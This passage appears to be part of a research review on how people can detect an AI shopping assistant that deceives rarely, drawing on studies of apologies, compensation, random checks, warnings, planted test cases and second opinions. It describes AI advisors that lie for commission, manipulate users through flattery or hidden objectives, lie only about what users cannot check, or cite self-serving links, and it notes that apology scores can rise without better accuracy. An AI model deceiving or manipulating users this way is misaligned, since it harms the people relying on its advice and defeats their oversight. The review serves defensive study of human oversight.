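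Kim, Daneshi and colleagues think that people held the advisor responsible because the advisor was the one dealing with them. In the buyer's case, the AI talks to her and the company stays in the background. She might blame the assistant as a faulty tool, or she might blame the company, which certainly has motives. If she blames the company, research on organisations is the better guide. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarise that research and report that organisations lose more trust through failures of integrity than failures of competence, and that apologies are less effective at repairing trust after failures of integrity.

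### Repair that costs nothing

An apology should change the buyer's opinion of the assistant only if an honest assistant is more likely to apologise than a deceptive one. This may often be true of people, because admitting fault is embarrassing and some liars are too proud to do it. A language model can easily produce the same apology whether it is honest or deceptive. If both kinds of assistant always apologise, the apology isn't evidence either way, and the buyer's confidence should stay where it was after the false charge.

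People do not always reason this way. Schweitzer's participants knew that messages cost nothing to send, but in the third round a promise still won back the trust of many whose partner had been selfish without lying, even though they had not yet seen the partner return any money. The promise was kept only because the researchers had arranged it, and the same promise from a partner who meant to keep taking the money would presumably have worked equally well in that round.

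People who knew that their partner had lied were less likely to trust the partner's promise. The buyer would be similarly wary only if she recognised the false charge as a lie. If she takes it for a mistake, a promise to check delivery terms more carefully may restore nearly all of her trust. None of these studies tested a promise made after a disguised lie. That would be the natural next experiment, ideally with a partner who sometimes breaks the promise.

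Some chatbot research already aims to improve apologies. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) cites a study of robots in which emotional, apologetic responses to errors improved trust and reduced frustration, while explanations improved understanding. Combining the two worked best. The paper also cites evidence that users can take a chatbot's silence after an error as withdrawal.

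Hill, Owen and Hough then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, instructions to recover from errors by identifying the error, reassuring the user, and then continuing the task. The tone varied with the task, such as warm for emotional support and polite for correcting grammar. Whether or not the model's first answer contained an error, the researchers replied that they did not think it was right and asked it to try again. Other instances of the model graded the responses, which scored 77% of the available points with the instructions and 49% without them.

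The researchers ran only eight conversations, none with human participants, so the experiment can't show whether users would trust the chatbot more. The nine grading criteria covered qualities such as reassurance, explanation and natural tone, but none measured whether the second answer was more accurate than the first. A developer could therefore raise the score without improving the advice. If the better apology also brought users back, their reliance would recover while the deception rate stayed the same.

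Compensation is harder to fake, because it costs more to an advisor that deceives more often. Suppose the company promises to pay the buyer whenever she shows that a recommendation was false. The promise makes a lie unprofitable, leaving aside any customers the company might lose, only if

payment > commission / discovery probability

If the commission on an ordinary order is 8 units and she discovers one lie in four, the payment has to exceed 32 units to make lying unprofitable. If she discovers only one in 20, it has to exceed 160. A company that only refunds the difference in price could keep profiting from lies and still look generous each time it was caught.

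## What helps people notice an advisor that seldom deceives?

An apology or a refund helps the produce buyer only after she has discovered a lie, and an assistant that lies on 2% of mornings gives her few chances to discover one. She might notice more lies by checking orders at random, practising on known failures, heeding warnings, deciding before she sees the advice, or asking someone else. A useful safeguard should make her follow deceptive advice less often while she still follows honest advice about as often as before.

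Most of the evidence comes from AI systems that made errors in about a quarter of cases or that manipulated people in every conversation. Both kinds of system give people far more to notice than the buyer's assistant does.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose the buyer picks mornings at random and phones the other wholesaler before she orders. If the assistant lies on a share *p* of mornings, then

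chance that *n* checks include at least one lie = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a user gets advice from an AI assistant every morning and can check it with a five-minute phone call. If the assistant lies 2% of the time, she needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. She would need only 29 checks at a 10% rate, and 598 at 0.5%. If she checks one morning in five, 149 checks take 745 mornings and more than 12 hours on the phone. Over that period, the assistant tells about 15 lies and she catches about three.

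Random checks should rarely lead her to reject good advice, because a call that confirms an honest recommendation gives her no reason to reject it. But a run of checks that find nothing wrong could make her less careful on the mornings she doesn't check, as feedback on honest advice seems to have done in Jones's experiments. The company that runs the assistant must also be unable to predict which orders she will check, or it can steer her on the rest.

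Checking doesn't expose an assistant that lies only about what its user can't check. Suppose a buyer checks her assistant's advice against another wholesaler's prices, but one order in ten is a special order that the wholesaler won't price unless she commits to buy. If the assistant lies only about special orders, an overall deception rate of 2% means that it lies about one in five of them. She could check every ordinary order for years without finding a lie, but that record would be evidence only about ordinary orders. If she could get special orders priced, perhaps by paying for quotes, checking 14 of them would give her a 95% chance of catching a lie.

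Checks can also be wrong. Prices move during the day, so a buyer who calls in the afternoon may conclude that the assistant lied when it told the truth that morning. If 5% of checks give the wrong answer, 149 checks will show about ten apparent lies, only three of them real. An honest assistant would appear to lie seven or eight times. The buyer would need roughly 700 checks before the difference reached two standard errors, and she would have to know how often her checks were wrong.

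Delayed feedback causes a different problem. If each result takes 50 mornings to arrive, she follows one more lie on average before she learns about the first, and by then she may have forgotten the assistant's reason. The experiments described earlier gave feedback immediately or never, so they do not show how much delay weakens learning.

### Practice on known failures

The buyer could also study the assistant's failures before she relies on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people and an AI whose errors were not meant to mislead. Participants judged whether hotel reviews came from guests or from people who had never stayed there. They answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict with the most influential words highlighted, and could change their answer. The AI judged eight in ten reviews correctly.

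Between two sets of ten reviews, about three quarters of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight other reviews. They decided whether each of its verdicts was right, corrected its highlights, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The debugging exercise did not help participants accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept it 64% of the time before and 61% afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. These changes did not differ detectably from those in the control group, so debugging may not have caused them. Participants may instead have become tired, as sessions averaged 51 minutes.

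The examples may have made the exercise less effective. The AI was wrong about half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the others, so people saw it perform much worse in the exercise than it did afterwards. They already underrated it, guessing that it got about 58% of reviews right when it got 80%. Among those who saw its worst errors first, the share switching to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%, although the order of the examples had no statistically detectable effect.

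Training people to spot a rare deceiver makes this problem worse. At a deception rate of 2%, a realistic set of 50 examples contains one lie on average. A set with enough lies to learn from makes lies seem more common than they are, so the trainer would at least have to tell the buyer the true rate.

### Briefings and live warnings

According to inoculation theory in psychology, people resist a manipulative technique better if they have already met a weakened form of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this theory to AI and argues that people need to experience an AI's failures as well as hear about them. It draws on misinformation research, including a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques.

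Research on inoculation is fairly encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

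Poonsiriwong and colleagues then tested briefings and warnings with 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants in ten of its 28 replies, for instance by flattering them or by warmly praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than a nearby one. Some participants read a briefing about such tactics beforehand, and some of these also wrote their own example. For others, an animated dog barked a warning beside the chat when a separate AI model detected a tactic. Some of them could dismiss the warning, while others had to write a reply before continuing.

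Without any help, participants went along with 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Warnings that they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%, the only significant reduction. Participants who had to write a reply went along with 63.0%, which did not differ detectably from either of the other rates. Neither type of briefing significantly reduced compliance, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

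The warnings affected people's choices more than whether they noticed manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and those with warnings did not flag detectably more. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they cannot show whether the warnings also made people refuse honest ones.

A larger experiment has the same limitation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky choices. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants were warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a label under each manipulative reply and could open an explanation of the tactic and motive. Their beliefs moved 78% less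 towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without labels. But the chatbot was manipulative with everyone, so distrusting everything it said would have protected people as well as careful judgement.

These labels were also unrealistically accurate, because the chatbot chose its tactic in advance and the researchers took the label from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, its agreement with human judges was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. In the Watchdog study the judges reached 0.78, probably because its scripted tactics, such as a chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread, were more blatant.

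When deception is rare, even a good detector would give many false warnings. The two judges in the Watchdog study each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies where the script called for it, and wrongly saw it in 2 of 99 ordinary replies. At a deception rate of 2%, an equally accurate detector would give the buyer about 37 warnings in 1,000 recommendations. It would catch about 18 of the 20 lies, but the other 19 or so warnings would be about honest advice. These figures assume that lies look different from honest advice, and a false delivery charge may not.

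Neither study followed people beyond a single session, so they can't show how long the protection lasts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people stop attending to warnings they see repeatedly, although varying a warning's appearance can slow this. They also cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. Telling the buyer about the commission may therefore protect her less than expected.

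### Planted test cases

Threats are also rare in airport baggage screening, and many airports respond by adding fake ones. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into some X-ray images of passengers' bags, so that screeners see threats more often. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this and that the method also identifies screeners who detect too few threats.

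Planted threats are meant to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Making threats more common should therefore lead screeners to miss fewer of them but stop more harmless bags. This prediction is inferred from experiments on how often targets appear, and the gain at a real airport could be smaller.

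In the buyer's case, planted lies would probably make her quicker to question any delivery charge, true or false, but no better at telling which are false. The added doubt would help her if she responded by phoning the other wholesaler, but hurt her if she rejected the advice instead.

The number of planted cases needed also grows quickly when real ones are rare. Raising the share of false recommendations from 2% to 10% would take about 18 planted lies for every 200 real recommendations. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of breast cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Reaching 10% in that screening would take about 107 fake cancer cases for every 1,000 women screened.

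The fakes also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that planted images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Similarly, a buyer who practised on crude lies might learn to catch only crude ones.

None of the experiments on AI advice described here planted false recommendations among real ones to keep people alert. The debugging exercise in He's study came closest, but it presented the failures separately, and participants were told to look for them. A proper trial would need someone other than the advisor's owner to write the false recommendations, and each one would have to be revealed before the buyer acted on it.

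### Answering before seeing the advice

The buyer could choose a wholesaler herself before she reads the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of slowing people down: a button they had to click to see the advice and a 30-second wait. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. These errors were deliberate but not meant to mislead anyone. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient.

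| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Three slower versions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Slowing people down made them follow wrong advice less often, but they still did much worse than people with no AI on the questions where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they also used good advice less. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% of the time with the slower versions. There was no detectable difference between the three slower versions, so answering first has no proven advantage over a 30-second wait.

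This tradeoff gets worse as bad advice becomes rarer. If the same differences held for an assistant that lies 2% of the time, in 1,000 decisions the buyer would get about 4 more right when it lied and 49 fewer right when it was honest. She would gain overall only if a right decision when the assistant lied was worth more than about 13 times as much as one when it was honest. That could be true of a wedding order, so she might answer first on big orders but not on small ones such as lettuce.

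People who have already answered a question also tend to stick to their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people mostly rejected its advice, adopting its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

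### Consulting a second source

Berger and colleagues propose getting a second opinion from someone the AI has not influenced. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers used the answers people had already given in the ten datasets to calculate how this would have worked.

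Having a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagree would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it does little against bad advice. Accuracy was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right, because the second person sided with it in 71% of disagreements, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong, because the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People seem to find many of the cases that the AI gets wrong hard too. A deceptive advisor could exploit this by lying about questions that most people misjudge. The method also needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task.

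Showing people a second opinion beside an AI's advice can make them less likely to follow the advice, even when it is correct. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was correct on 15 of them and was not designed to deceive. In the first of three experiments, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's opinion. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

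The effect was strongest when the second opinion contradicted the AI. The coefficients in the researchers' model imply the following rates for a typical participant and review, using second opinions from people who usually agreed with the AI:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion contradicts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87% | 67% |
| Followed wrong advice | 79% | 55% |
| Discrimination | 8 points | 12 points |

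Most of the change is a general drop in reliance on the AI. Participants also took longer to decide when the person giving the second opinion often disagreed with the AI. In the second experiment, with 516 people, believing that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no detectable difference. Accuracy fell in two of the four groups that received second opinions in that experiment.

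The third experiment, with 336 people, offered a second opinion only on request. Participants no longer needed extra time, but as a whole they still refused correct advice more often. Those who asked for at least one second opinion followed wrong advice less often without refusing correct advice more often, though only if the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. They had chosen to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

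When a second assistant disagrees with the first, the buyer would do better to phone the other wholesaler than to reject the first assistant's advice. Suppose the second assistant names the cheaper wholesaler 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first assistant's lies. In 1,000 mornings, it would contradict 98 honest recommendations and 18 of the 20 lies. If the buyer rejected the advice on all 116 of those mornings, she would lose more than five honest recommendations for each lie she avoided. If she phoned instead, she would catch the 18 lies and lose no good advice. The same number of calls on random mornings would catch about two lies.

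A second source helps only if it is independent. An assistant that earns a commission from the same wholesaler, or takes its delivery charges from the same false price list, will repeat the lie.

More detail from the same advisor may not help people notice when its advice is bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that was right 75% of the time. Richer displays of its advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell correct advice from flawed advice.

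Links to outside sources may be more useful than explanations, because they let people check a claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment where a language model gave right or wrong answers, with or without explanations and clickable sources. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations can increase people's reliance on such answers, while sources can help them reject wrong ones. However, a deceptive assistant can choose links that support its story, so a buyer who wants to know a delivery charge, for example, is safer looking it up herself.
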